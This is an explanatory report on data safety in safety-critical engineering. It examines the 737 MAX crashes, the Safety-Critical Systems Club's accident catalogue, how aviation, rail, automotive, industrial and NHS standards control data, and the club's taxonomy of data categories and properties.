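
A hospital can reduce this kind of risk without settling who was at fault. It can treat a new protocol as a change to safety-related data, measure the dose on a test object before scanning any patients, and compare the doses from the first few scans with the expected figure. These steps are a small burden compared with 18 months of overdoses.

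### The Boeing 737 MAX: data or design?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 flew into the sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit the ground in March 2019. The Safety-Critical Systems Club identifies MCAS, a piece of flight control software, as the principal cause of both crashes.

Boeing had fitted larger engines to the 737 and mounted them higher and further forward, which made the aircraft tend to pitch up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS countered this by pushing the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly until the crew could no longer recover.

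The club finds many data failures in the events that led to the Lion Air crash. A calibration error during an earlier repair made the aircraft's sensor read 21 degrees too high. The evidence that engineers had tested the sensor after fitting it was erroneous, and 31 pages were missing from the maintenance log. The pilots on the previous flight had the same trouble but did not report all of it. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, and a function that should have told crews when the two sensors disagreed was not switched on. During flight testing, Boeing changed the settings to give MCAS more authority over the aircraft but did not reassess the safety impact.

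The Lion Air crash was arguably a data accident because a sensor gave MCAS a wrong reading. MCAS responded to the sensor as its designers intended, and with a correct reading it would not have forced the aircraft down. Several of the other failures also deprived pilots or mechanics of information they needed.

The case for "design" is stronger. According to the club's account, the calibration mistake affected only the Lion Air aircraft, so correcting it would not have saved the Ethiopian one. Engineers have to assume that sensors will sometimes fail, and a design that compared the two sensors could have saved both aircraft. For example, if one sensor correctly reported an angle of 5 degrees and the other reported 26, a version of MCAS designed to do nothing when the readings differed by more than a few degrees would not have pushed the nose down.

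The MAX also differs from the infusion pump, which has nothing to check its limits against, because MCAS had a second, independent source of the same information and did not use it. The club names redundancy as a mitigation that Boeing left unused, which more or less concedes that the fault was in the design, since it is designers who add redundancy.

The club also defines data very broadly. It classes the missing description in the pilots' manual as unavailable staffing data, though most people would call it a training failure. If every gap in a manual or a conversation counts as a data failure, then nearly every accident involves one, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. Design problems better describe what the two crashes had in common. The data view is still useful for tracing how a wrong reading went uncorrected through a repair, a test and a flight report.

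### The catalogue as evidence

The catalogue grew from 28 cases in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2020) edition, the first to include the MAX, to 32 in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2021) edition, which added the Covid-19 spreadsheet. Version 3.7 has 38 cases. Thirteen involve aircraft, and others come from ships, hospitals, railways, spacecraft and policing. The club calls the cases "war stories" and classes them as discursive.

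The oldest entry is the Battle of Agincourt in 1415. According to the club, the French underestimated the English longbow because they judged it by their experience of crossbows, so their knowledge lacked integrity, completeness, accuracy, fidelity and timeliness. This is an entertaining way to teach the vocabulary, but it has very little to do with engineering, because the French had no data-driven system and the club's explanation of their thinking is partly a guess. Another entry covers the Post Office Horizon accounting system, whose faults led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local post offices. It is far more relevant, even though the harm was mostly not physical injury.

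The club acknowledges most of the catalogue's limits. It says it selected the cases arbitrarily, that the list is not exhaustive and that it took its references at face value. It also says that its analysis should not undermine any official investigation.

Some entries in the catalogue are out of date or differ from the official account. In February 2025 the club still described the Rescue 116 investigation as continuing, more than three years after the final report. On the Cambrian line it counted seven trains without restrictions, while RAIB counted four. The extra three were probably the last trains of the previous evening. The newest events in version 3.7 date from 2021, so the catalogue doesn't show how often data has contributed to accidents since then.

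Hindsight is a more serious problem than a few outdated entries. Black Rock's absence from the terrain database looks like an obvious danger after a helicopter has hit it, but before the crash it was one possible omission among all the islands, masts and cliffs that such a database might lack. The catalogue cannot show that a team doing a data safety analysis beforehand would have picked it out. Hindsight also affects the choice of properties, because someone who knows the outcome can nearly always find one that failed. Integrity appears in 21 of the 38 entries and verifiability in 15, which may reflect how broad these words are as much as what happened in the accidents.

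The catalogue also doesn't give the total number of comparable accidents investigated over the same period. Its 38 accidents would be nearly 10% of 400 but less than 0.1% of 40,000. It leaves out the far more numerous occasions when somebody spotted a data error in time or the error did no harm. It therefore cannot show how common data errors are, whether they are becoming more frequent, or whether they matter more than software faults or tired crews.

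Most of the accidents had several causes, and the entries do not measure how much the data contributed. A British military Hermes 450 drone crashed in Afghanistan in 2011 after its crew loaded a wrong landing parameter. The parameter made the drone abort its landing, which put extra strain on an engine that was already overheating. The inquiry found that the engine failed for lack of oil and listed the parameter among thirteen contributory factors. Correct data might have let the drone land before the engine failed, but the oil problem would have remained.

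A few well-documented cases show that data errors can contribute to accidents even when the software and hardware are not faulty. In March 2015, a Turkish Airlines A330 landed partly off the runway at Kathmandu. Its navigation database contained coordinates for a planned runway change that the authorities had since withdrawn, and the coordinates were inaccurate even for the planned position. The aircraft touched down to the left of the centre line, its nose gear collapsed, and the airline had to write the aircraft off. Another of the airline's crews had reported the error on 2 March, but the airline had not corrected the database by the time of the accident.

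The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 3)* (2026) states that mistakes in data and inappropriate uses of it "have been factors in a number of documented accidents and incidents". Documented cases are enough to support this claim, which doesn't depend on how often such accidents happen.

The catalogue can also suggest what to look for, since some mistakes, such as those involving default values, recur in unrelated industries. In 2014 a booking agent at the Australian airline Qantas left a school party of 87 children recorded as adults, each with a standard weight of 87 kilograms. If the children weighed 40 kilograms on average, the aircraft was about 4.1 tonnes lighter than its crew believed, with most of the difference at the back, where the children sat. The aircraft felt nose-heavy, and its speed at take-off was about 25 knots above the calculated safety speed.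 In 2012 the crew of another Boeing 737, at Chambéry in France, forgot to enter the aircraft's weight in a tablet-style flight computer, which used the figure from the previous flight. The aircraft's tail hit the runway.

After the Chambéry incident, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch noted earlier accidents and incidents that had also involved wrong take-off calculations. It thought many more had probably gone unreported, because a slightly weak take-off is easy to miss. This is better evidence of a recurring problem than the catalogue alone, since the investigators had looked at many events of the same kind. On this evidence, a team analysing a new system could reasonably ask what value the system uses when somebody leaves a field blank, and who would notice.

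## How sector standards control data

When the working group first met in 2013, its members agreed that existing safety standards did not address data sufficiently. By then, aviation had had a standard for processing its data since 1998, and the European railway software standard had a clause on the data that adapts a system to each site. Whether they were right depends on what counts as sufficient, and the answer differs a good deal between industries.

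### Aviation's data chain

Aviation has gone furthest, probably because its databases combine data from many countries and change every 28 days. The standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe published the 2015 edition of aviation's main data standard as DO-200B and ED-76A. It applies to databases of navigation data, terrain, obstacles and airport layouts. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) explains how a company can show that it meets the standard.

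The data passes along a chain that starts when a state publishes official information about its airspace and airports. A data provider collects this information from many states and puts it into a common format, an avionics manufacturer converts it for its own equipment, and the airline loads it into the aircraft. Each user in the chain gives its supplier data quality requirements, which cover accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format.

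The FAA assesses a supplier's process rather than every item in its databases. The supplier documents its procedures, audits itself at least once a year and receives a letter of acceptance. A Type 1 letter, such as the one the FAA (2023) sent to Boeing Digital Aviation Solutions, confirms that the process is sound. A Type 2 letter also confirms that the data works with particular equipment, and it allows an airline to load each new database without seeking approval for a change to the aircraft.

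Suppliers that learn of a confirmed error that could affect safety must tell their customers and the FAA within 72 hours. A supplier has no duty to revalidate data from an official source or from another supplier with a letter, although the FAA recommends checking it whenever possible. The airline is ultimately responsible for making sure that the data is good enough for its use.

Aircraft had relied on these navigation databases since the 1970s, but the FAA had no way to oversee them before 2005. The working group's complaint would have been fair during those three decades, but by 2013 it was out of date for navigation data.

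EUROCAE's *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024) is a new European edition of the standard, ED-76B, and EUROCAE (2024) corrected an editorial error in it six months later. Its American counterpart is DO-200C, which the consultancy AFuzion already covers in its training material. However, the FAA's circular, which the agency still listed as active in December 2025, refers to DO-200B.

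### Grades and numerical targets

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sorts the data that states publish into three classes. The classes are based on the probability that corrupted data would put an aircraft's safe flight and landing at severe risk. This probability is high for critical data, low for essential data and very low for routine data.

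*ICAO Data Quality Requirements* (Sempeles, 2018) reports that ICAO once gave each class a numerical target of one corrupted item in 100 million for critical data, one in 100,000 for essential data and one in 1,000 for routine data. These targets would allow 50 corrupted entries in a database of 50,000 obstacles if all the entries were routine, and one in every two such databases if they were all essential.

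Nobody could confirm the strictest of these targets by inspection, because a checker would have to examine about 300 million items and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 million is corrupt. ICAO's later wording describes procedures instead. For routine data, an organisation must avoid corruption during processing. For essential data, it must make sure that corruption does not happen at any stage, adding processes where needed. For critical data, it must also analyse the whole system for threats to integrity and fully mitigate them.

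DO-200B has a matching grade for suppliers, the data process assurance level, which determines how much verification and validation they must do. Level 1 covers critical data, level 2 essential data and level 3 routine data, so the strictest grade has the lowest number, unlike in the guidance's scale. The supplier or its customer sets the level by working out how an error would affect the aircraft. If a database contains data at different levels, the FAA recommends treating all of it at the strictest one. Level 3 data does not need FAA acceptance, on the grounds that errors in it have no effect on safety.

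That assumption suits some aircraft better than others. According to Sempeles, ICAO classes the heights of obstacles far from airports as routine data and allows errors of up to 30 metres. An airliner at cruising altitude has plenty of margin for that, but Rescue 116 was flying at 200 feet (61 metres) when it hit Black Rock, so a 30-metre error would have been about half its height above the sea.

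### An obstacle height on its way to the cockpit

Suppose a surveyor measures a new mast near an airport and finds its top is 187 metres above sea level. Obstacle heights in this area are essential data and must be accurate to within 3 metres.

The airport's operator is the first organisation with a duty to protect this figure. Uganda's regulator, the CAA, for example, requires operators to ensure that their data is accurate and to preserve its integrity from the survey to the next user. The national information service then publishes the height. Tanzania's regulator, TCAA, holds the information service to the same requirements while it transfers the data. ICAO also requires a record of which organisations originated, sent or altered the data, what each did and when.

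The data provider adds the mast to its obstacle database, and the avionics manufacturer converts the database for its warning system. This conversion can change the content of the data as well as its format. *From Signal Inspection to Data Validation (2026)* describes the equivalent step for navigation data, in which the converter removes or flags types of flight path that the target computer cannot process. The FAA requires each supplier to list such omissions in a release statement, which the airline must read before it loads the data.

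If a transmission fault changes 187 to 183, each organisation can detect the error with a checksum, a number calculated from the file that almost always changes if the file does. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random change in 4.3 billion.

A clerk who types 178 instead of 187 causes a worse problem. The records show the mast 9 metres too low, three times the permitted error, but every checksum still passes because the file is intact. ICAO defines integrity as assurance that data has not been lost or altered since it originated, so the wrong height still has full integrity. The provider may accept it without validation because it comes from an official source. Someone would have to compare the figure with a second survey or another independent source to find the mistake.

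If the clerk records the height as 187 feet, the top of the mast appears to be 57 metres above sea level. A simple program will reject the entry if the ground there is 95 metres above sea level. The chain is good at catching alterations and absurd values, but a plausible error at the source can reach the cockpit.

The 2015 landing at Kathmandu happened two days after another crew reported the inaccurate runway coordinates, so a supplier could have met the FAA's 72-hour limit and still been too late.

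### Aviation data outside the chain

The FAA's circular does not cover states, which follow ICAO's rules. It also does not apply to configuration files, parameter files or the look-up tables that adapt equipment to an aircraft. Engineers handle many of these files and tables under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-DAT* (2017), the European regulator's version of the rules, also excludes databases that are part of the approved design of an aircraft or engine, such as engine power settings.

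The data standard would therefore not cover the torque calibration figures that may have gone missing from the A400M's engines. It would also not cover the weight that the crew at Chambéry forgot to enter, because that weight was never part of a database. Even the take-off performance data in a pilot's tablet is outside the European certification scheme if the airline monitors it and doesn't load it into certified equipment.

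Airlines can also ask a supplier to insert the airline's own data, which the industry calls tailored data. The airline is solely responsible for this data, and the supplier must not pass it on to anyone else. According to EASA, the first provider to use data from outside the official sources takes on the originator's responsibility and must check the data against something else, such as satellite images.

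### Railways

The current European standard for railway software is EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). It replaced EN 50128, which was withdrawn on 30 October 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *EN 50128:2011*. Britain switched earlier, according to the foreword to the British edition by BSI (2023).

EN 50716 has a clause on application data, which adapts approved general software to a particular site or train. This data might describe the signals at a station or set how long a train's doors sound a warning before they close. The data takes the integrity level of the function it serves, so a file that controls a level 4 function needs level 4 methods.

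The clause divides the work by role. A designer writes a plan for preparing the data, including the tools to use. A requirements manager specifies what the site needs, and a tester specifies and runs the tests. A verifier then checks that the data is complete, correct and compatible with the general software. For safety-related software, the team must also analyse how the preparation process, including its tools and procedures, could fail. At levels 1 to 4, an assessor also examines the process.

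Functional testing, which compares what the system does with what it should do, is mandatory at every level. At levels 1 and 2, a team can combine it with tables that specify the data. At levels 3 and 4, the team can add checklists and formal design reviews to the tests and tables, or choose another approved combination that includes simulation. For these two levels, the standard also highly recommends formal proof that the data is correct, though neither approved combination includes it.

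In the earlier interlocking example, somebody left a track section out of the rule for signal 5. Factory tests based on the site plan should expose the omission if the plan shows the section, but they will probably pass if it doesn't. The standard then requires tests in the complete installation, which might reveal the mistake, provided somebody compares them with the real track. The standard also allows a team to verify the tool that produces the data instead of the data, but even a tool that works correctly will reproduce errors in the plan.

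The clause partly settles Faulkner's argument over whether such rules are software. Application software that determines how the system responds to its inputs must meet the full software requirements. But the standard also gives an interlocking's signalling principles as an example of what application data may implement, so an engineer can still argue that such rules are either software or data.

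Once the system is in service, a railway may install a new version of the general software only after showing that the existing data will work with it or revising the data. Changes to the data must follow the same maintenance rules as changes to software, including an analysis of their effects on safety.

The clause is a poor fit for data that staff create while trains are running, such as the temporary speed restrictions on the Cambrian lines. EN 50716 would apply to the software that stored and sent these restrictions, but its process for preparing application data assumes a designer, a test specification and a release note, and nobody would follow that process each time a signaller adds a speed limit. The clause also sets no quality requirements for test data, so a simulation could use an unrealistic set of train movements. Older systems are largely exempt until someone makes a major change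 to them.

The standard lists machine learning as not recommended at levels 1 to 4. Developers may still use it, but they must record their reasons.

### General industry and cars

IEC 61508 now covers data more fully than the edition Faulkner criticised. The 2010 edition of its software part, IEC 61508-3, has requirements for systems whose safety functions depend largely on configuration data. Developers must use appropriate techniques to prevent faults when they design, produce, load or change the data, and must document how they configure the system. They must also protect data structures against corruption.

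An informative annex on data-driven systems suggests how to scale the work to the configurer's freedom. Someone who sets a few values on a smart sensor needs to do much less than someone who can define most of a controller's logic. The distinction is sensible, but "appropriate techniques" leaves much to the developer's judgment. The requirements also focus on configuration, so a chemical plant that buys a table of reaction temperatures gets little specific help with deciding whether the supplier measured them correctly.

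The car industry's counterpart is ISO 26262. In the 2018 edition, an annex to the software part, ISO 26262-6, separates configuration data from calibration data. Configuration data controls the software build, for example by including or leaving out a function. Calibration data supplies values after the build, such as the engine's idle speed or a code for left-hand drive.

The car maker or its supplier must specify the permitted values and units of this data and any dependencies between them, and must verify the values they choose. Configuration data takes the highest integrity level of any software that uses it. The software must also detect unintended changes to safety-related calibration data. The standard suggests doing this with plausibility checks, duplicate copies and error-detecting codes.

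These measures work best against corruption. Suppose a car calculates its speed from the rotation of its wheels, and the factory loads a tyre circumference of 2.1 metres into a car whose tyres have a circumference of 1.9 metres. The value is plausible, every copy agrees and the code is valid, but the calculated speed will be about 10% too high. Only a check against the actual car will find the mistake. The annex also does not cover data that arrives from outside while the car is in use, such as the road sign database that lacked a stop sign in Safe Autonomy's example.

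### Health software in England

England's two standards for health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160, address data safety by managing hazards to patients. DCB0129, published as NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that put the software into use. Each manufacturer or organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and produce a safety case. The 2018 edition of DCB0129 extended the standard to medical devices.

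A good team will include data in this work. When a hospital moves its prescriptions to a new system, the team might realise that a dose of 100 micrograms could arrive as 100 milligrams, which is a thousand times too much. The manufacturer can make the import program reject unfamiliar units, and the hospital can compare a sample of the transferred records with the originals. But the standards have no separate grade for data and no equivalent of aviation's requirements for accuracy, completeness and timeliness, so the transfer may go unexamined if nobody thinks of it as a hazard.

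Dividing the work between the manufacturer and the hospital also leaves data suppliers under less scrutiny. A company that supplies only a list of drug interactions may not be the manufacturer of the software that uses it. The manufacturer or the hospital has to notice that the software depends on the list and decide what evidence to ask for.

NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026. The existing edition of DCB0129 was still active in August. The revision could usefully cover supply arrangements for clinical data.

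### How far the claim holds

The working group's claim is weakest for aviation databases and railway configuration data. Both have named responsibilities, independent checks and rules for change, which go beyond a general instruction to consider data. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also undermine the broadest form of the claim, but they leave more to the developer and concentrate on data that configures software. The claim is strongest for English health software, where the standards address data only through general hazard analysis.

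It also holds to some extent in the stronger sectors, because a standard usually covers data that arrives as a controlled product. The accidents often involved less controlled data, such as a speed limit that staff had added, a weight that a pilot had not entered or a passenger list with the wrong ages. A project can fully comply with its sector's data standard and still have nobody responsible for such entries.

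In some respects the sector standards are stricter than the guidance. Version 3.7 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance does not cover staff competence or organisational structure. EN 50716 sets requirements for the competence and independence of the people who prepare railway data, and EASA expects a second, suitably trained person to sign off each release of an aviation database.

A standard's own data objectives normally take precedence over the guidance, so aviation rules decide how accurate a mast's height must be and how much checking it needs. The guidance might add only a question about who compared the published height with the survey. Its methods are much more useful to a hospital moving its prescription data, because DCB0160 sets few data objectives.

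## Data artefacts, categories and properties

The working group offers the concepts of artefacts, categories and properties to help a team such as the hospital's work out what could go wrong with its data.

A data artefact can be one item or many. Version 4.0 of the guidance requires only that it give a useful view of the data that a system produces, processes or uses. A category is the role the data plays in the system's life, such as configuring or testing it. A property is "a characteristic that can be exhibited by a data artefact", such as being complete or up to date.

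### Stating a hazard

A hazard typically arises when an artefact loses a property, and whether it has lost the property depends on its use. A full statement of a hazard therefore names a property, an artefact and a use, such as the loss of integrity of a patient's blood group when a nurse uses the record to choose blood for a transfusion. An error in the record could kill the patient. If the hospital uses the same record only to work out what share of its 10,000 patients have each blood group, the error shifts the result by 0.01 percentage points and endangers nobody.

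The team also has to decide how finely to divide the data. In version 3.7, the Safety-Critical Systems Club gives "patient data" and "blood group" as two possible artefacts. It recommends starting with the broadest artefacts that fit the description of the system, which keeps the list short, and splitting them where the team needs more detail. An artefact is worth splitting when its parts need different properties. A blood group rarely changes, but a potassium reading can be out of date within hours, so "loss of timeliness of patient data" is too vague to act on.

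Blood groups and potassium readings can both be stored data in the club's scheme, so the team cannot infer from the category how recent a potassium reading must be. As Inge points out, properties vary independently of category.

Version 4.0 gives properties more weight than categories. The normative Volume 1 lists the properties and requires any organisation claiming conformance to produce a list of risks linked to artefacts and properties. The detail on categories is in Volume 2, which is informative, so using categories is optional.

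### What the categories cover

Version 3.7 has 25 categories in six groups. The examples in this table are for a hospital's infusion pumps.

| Group | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Predictive; scope, assumption and context; requirements; interface; reference or lookup | The assumption that only adult wards will use the pump |
| Implementation | Design and development; software; verification | The drug names and rates that testers enter |
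| Configuration | Machine learning; infrastructure; behavioural; adaptation | The setting that lets nurses override a limit |
| Capability | Staffing | The list of technicians qualified to calibrate pumps |
| The built system | Asset; performance; release; instructional; evolution; end of life; stored; dynamic; twinning | The date of each pump's last calibration |
| Compliance and liability | Standards and regulatory; justification; investigation | The pump's log, which investigators read after an overdose |

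The machine learning category contains training data. The list has included twinning data, which keeps a digital model matched to its physical object, since 2022. Trustworthiness is a "meta-property" outside the six groups, for data about how far people can trust other data. It would apply to the record of a second pharmacist's check on the drug library.

The categories are mainly a checklist for finding artefacts. A team compares them with the description of its system and notes what data it has of each kind. The six groups may be enough for a low-risk system, while a team with a high-risk system might go through all 25 categories, even if it only records that some are irrelevant. The club also suggests listing the system's functions and asking what data each one needs. It then recommends checking the result against every stage of the system's life, so that the team does not consider only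 live operation.

Test data is easy to forget because it never reaches a patient. Suppose the pump's software drops decimal points, so that a limit of 2.5 millilitres an hour becomes 25. If every limit in the test library is a whole number, the pump will pass its tests and go onto the wards with a dangerous fault. The test data would be accurate but too limited to expose the fault.

Staff records affect safety when someone acts on them. If the hospital's list still includes a technician whose certificate has lapsed, a manager may send that person to calibrate the pumps. Similarly, a nurse who correctly follows a wrong instruction can harm a patient.

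A single accident can involve several kinds of data. In 2010 an infant boy died at Advocate Lutheran Hospital in the United States after staff entered incorrect information in an electronic order for an intravenous drip. Someone had also turned off the automatic alerts, and the bag had the wrong label. The order was dynamic data, the alert setting was behavioural data and the label was arguably instructional data, so a team that examined only the orders would have missed the other two problems.

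The categories overlap, and even the working group does not always apply them consistently. It classed the missing description of MCAS in the Boeing 737 MAX pilots' manual as staffing data, although its own table gives manuals as an example of instructional data. The inconsistency probably does little harm in a checklist, as long as the team lists the manual under one heading or the other.

### The 24 properties

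The Safety-Critical Systems Club lists 24 properties in version 4.0 of its guidance and says the list is not exhaustive. The properties fall roughly into five groups, though the club does not classify them this way.

The first family of properties concerns whether the content is right. Integrity means that the data is correct, true and unaltered. Accuracy means that it has enough detail for its intended use. Resolution is the smallest difference between two values that the system can store, display or transfer. Fidelity is how well the data matches the real thing it describes. Consistency means that all the data follows one view of the world, for example by using the same units. Consistency failed in 2012, when a ground control station had the wrong configuration after switching from MQ-1 to MQ-9 military drones. Any throttle position short of full forward commanded reverse thrust, so the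 drone slowed until it stalled and crashed.

Other properties concern the amount of data and its order. Completeness means that nothing is missing, continuity that a regular stream has no gaps, and sequencing that the data stays in the required order. A glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes should produce 288 a day. If an hour's readings disappear, the record is no longer complete or continuous. If all 288 are there but in the wrong order, falling blood sugar could look like rising blood sugar, and the patient might get insulin when they need sugar. The Goldilocks property means that there is neither too much data nor too little.

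Data must also reach the right people in time and in a form they can use. Timeliness means the data is as up to date as its use requires, and availability means authorised users can get it on demand. Priority means urgent data goes ahead of routine data. Format means those who need the data can read it. Intended destination or usage means the data goes only to those who should have access, and accessibility means only those who should see it can see it. Clarity means nothing hides or obscures the data.

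Three properties apply when data should go out of use. If a manufacturer withdraws a drug, for example, lifetime covers when the drug's entry in the library expires, suppression means that no pump uses the entry again, and disposability means that the hospital can delete it permanently. If the hospital deletes the entry from its pumps but later restores an old backup that contains it, the entry is no longer suppressed.

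The remaining properties let people check and understand data. Traceability links data to its source, history is an audit trail of changes, and verifiability means people can check the data and show it is correct. Analysability and explainability are newer properties of this kind. Losing one of these properties rarely harms anyone directly, but it can let another loss continue unnoticed. The loss of verifiability at Cedars-Sinai helps explain why the radiation overdoses there went on for so long, but not why they began.

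### Too much data and data nobody can follow

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) added Goldilocks to the list in version 3.4, when it extended its advice on communications. A case involving a high-speed data bus, a connection shared by several safety-critical systems, prompted the addition. A transceiver, which sends and receives signals on the bus, failed and began transmitting random noise. The receivers checked each message with parity bits and a cyclic redundancy check, a code calculated from the message's contents. These checks were good enough for occasional errors, but the noise filled the bus, and several meaningless messages passed the checks every second, with potentially lethal results.

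For example, a 16-bit check passes about one random message in 65,536. If one corrupted message arrives each minute, one gets through about every 45 days. If 200,000 arrive each second, about three get through every second, and even a 32-bit check would pass one about every six hours. Each check passes the same fraction of corrupted messages at any rate, so a team that asks only whether each message has integrity may miss the danger. The receivers also need a rule for what to do when far too many messages fail, such as treating the whole bus as faulty.

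The working group admits that the name Goldilocks may mean little outside some cultures. It suggests a Chinese idiom meaning that too much is as bad as too little, and encourages readers to choose their own names.

In 2022 the group was still planning to add analysability and explainability, and version 3.7 includes both. Data is analysable if its size, type and format allow people to examine it usefully. It is explainable if someone can give a meaningful account of it to those who need one, including what a change to it would do. Two million prescription records are analysable if a hospital can use statistical software to find unusual doses in them. A pump's configuration file may have only 60 settings, but it is not explainable if none of the hospital's staff can say what setting 47 does. The club considers explainability particularly important for systems that learn.

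Clarity is new in version 4.0, and the club describes it in two ways. In its table of properties, clear data is visible and nothing masks or camouflages it. The accompanying text describes a different problem, that people may not know that data is available or where to find it. An important warning among 400 trivial ones is hard to see, while a warning in a folder that nobody knows about is easy to read but may go unread.

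### Missing and obscuring data

Clarity came from the group's work on dark data and dazzle data. The statistician David Hand uses "dark data" for important data that people do not have, and describes fifteen types. The club applied them to safety in an appendix first published in 2021, and added an appendix on dazzle data a year later.

Its main example of dark data is the space shuttle Challenger. Before the fatal launch in January 1986, a meeting considered whether cold weather could affect the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Those present looked only at the temperatures of earlier launches with O-ring problems, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit with no obvious pattern, and the launch went ahead. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, including the launches without problems reveals an obvious link between cold and O-ring trouble, and might have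 changed the decision. Checking the figures for errors would not have revealed the omission, because they could all have been correct.

A team can plan for a known gap in its data. If a supplier will not release the test records for a component, for example, the team can restrict how it uses the component or look for other evidence, such as an audit of the supplier. Unknown gaps are worse because nobody plans for them. Public Health England did not know at first that its spreadsheets were losing Covid-19 results. When an organisation finds missing data, the club expects it to examine the decisions it made without that data.

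Dazzle data is surplus, spurious or unexpected data that hides what matters. If a smoke alarm sounds whenever someone makes toast, people may remove its battery, and then it gives no warning of a real fire. The club also describes Qantas flight 72, on which a faulty unit labelled the aircraft's altitude of 37,012 feet as its angle of attack. The flight control computers read this as 50.625 degrees. They could ignore a brief spike by using a remembered value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike got through as that period ended, and the computers pitched the nose down. As on the noisy bus, the protection could handle isolated errors but not repeated ones.

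Dark data and dazzle data are both useful prompts, but the club's mapping of them to the properties is less helpful. In version 3.7 it marks dark data as affecting 18 of the 23 properties it then had, and dazzle data as affecting 13, which does little to narrow the search. It marks fidelity as unaffected by either, yet lists fidelity among the properties lost when Black Rock was missing from the Rescue 116 helicopter's terrain database.

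Version 4.0 requires any organisation claiming conformance to consider missing, hidden and obscured data and assess its impact. A team cannot list gaps it does not know about, so the most it can reasonably offer as evidence is a record of how it looked for them, for instance by counting records at both ends of a transfer or comparing two independent sources.

### Security and data quality

Security specialists usually aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The club's list includes integrity and availability, and covers confidentiality under "intended destination" and "accessibility". "Accessibility" is an unfortunate name, because it normally means that people can get at something, whereas the club means that the wrong people cannot see it.

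Security and safety sometimes conflict. A hospital system that locks an emergency doctor out of a patient's record keeps the record confidential but may hide a fatal allergy. A security failure can also be a safety failure, as when a leaked address leads a violent man to a former partner. Security work concentrates on people who should not have access, while most of the data errors in the club's accident catalogue were honest mistakes. Version 4.0 of the guidance also covers deliberate attacks by requiring organisations to analyse what malicious data could make a system do.

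ISO/IEC 25012, an international standard for data quality published in 2008, has fifteen characteristics. Six share a name with the club's properties: accuracy, completeness, consistency, traceability, availability and accessibility. In the standard, accessibility has its everyday meaning and includes access for people with disabilities. The standard's currentness is close to the club's timeliness, and its precision is close to the club's resolution. The standard also includes portability and recoverability, which the club does not list, but it has no separate characteristics for suppression, priority or sequencing.

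The more important difference is that a quality standard helps an organisation judge how well data meets its users' needs in general, while the club wants to know which shortcomings could lead to harm. An obstacle database with 99.9% of its 50,000 entries correct might score well for quality, but it has 50 wrong entries, and one could be for a mast beside a helicopter route. A company with a good data quality programme will already have much of the evidence it needs. Version 4.0 requires it to identify its existing quality requirements, but it still has to link them to hazards.

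### Hard cases

Accuracy and resolution are easy to confuse, and the club adds to the confusion by defining accuracy in two ways. Suppose the right limit for a drug is 5.4 millilitres an hour. If the pump stores only whole numbers, its resolution is too coarse and the nearest value it can hold is 5. If it stores tenths, the pharmacist can enter 5.4 but might enter 8.4 by mistake. The club's table defines accuracy as sufficient detail, so 8.4 is as accurate as 5.4 and the mistake is a loss of integrity. The glossary in the same volume gives accuracy its usual meaning of closeness to the true value, which makes 8.4 inaccurate. The table probably takes precedence, since the glossary is not part of the volume's normative list of definitions.

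Aviation and the club also define integrity differently. The mast height that a clerk mistyped as 178 metres has integrity under aviation's definition but not under the club's, which requires data to be true.

The difference between timeliness and lifetime is clearer. Suppose a hospital uses a patient's weight to calculate doses and treats each measurement as valid for seven days. If the patient loses 6 kilograms of fluid on the second day, the recorded weight is within its lifetime but no longer timely. If the weight has not changed by the eighth day, the record has expired but is still correct. A lifetime is a limit set in advance, which is useful because nobody can tell from a record alone whether its data is still correct.

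The club lists timeliness, lifetime and suppression as the properties lost at Chambéry, where a flight computer used the previous flight's weight. All three apply to the same outdated weight, but they can be protected in different ways. The crew could compare the weight with the current load sheet, the computer could give each weight an expiry time, or it could simply not carry a weight over to the next flight.

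The list of properties is harder to apply when correct data is used wrongly. In 2008 the ferry Pride of Canterbury ran onto a charted wreck. The crew had apparently been navigating mainly by an electronic chart system that was not approved for that purpose, and its settings would have kept the wreck off the screen. The club lists accuracy, completeness and intended destination or usage as the properties lost in this accident. Despite its name, the last is defined by who receives the data, not what they do with it. Clarity, which the club added later, fits the hidden wreck better. Neither property covers the decision to rely on an unapproved system. A team assessing the hazard can record that decision only in the part of the hazard statement that names the use.

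A number can also be right for one purpose and wrong for another. In 1965 the Gemini V spacecraft went off course because of the assumption that the Earth turns 360 degrees a day. That figure is right relative to the Sun, but relative to the stars the Earth turns about 361 degrees in 24 hours. The difference amounts to roughly 110 kilometres at the equator after one day.

Data can cause trouble without losing any property. In 2013 a C-130 Hercules transport aircraft landed at an airfield near the Dead Sea, 1,210 feet below sea level, and its navigation system stopped responding because its designers had not provided for altitudes lower than 400 feet below sea level. The altitude was correct, complete and up to date, so the fault was in the software. This may be why the club says only that hazards "typically" involve the loss of a property, and why version 4.0 of its guidance separately requires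 a search for unintended behaviour resulting from data.

Overlap between properties matters little while a team is looking for hazards. If one engineer classifies an incorrect drug limit as a loss of integrity and another as a loss of accuracy, both have found the error. Overlap does cause some repetition, since 40 artefacts and 24 properties make 960 combinations, but the club allows teams with low-risk or medium-risk systems to select the most relevant properties beforehand.

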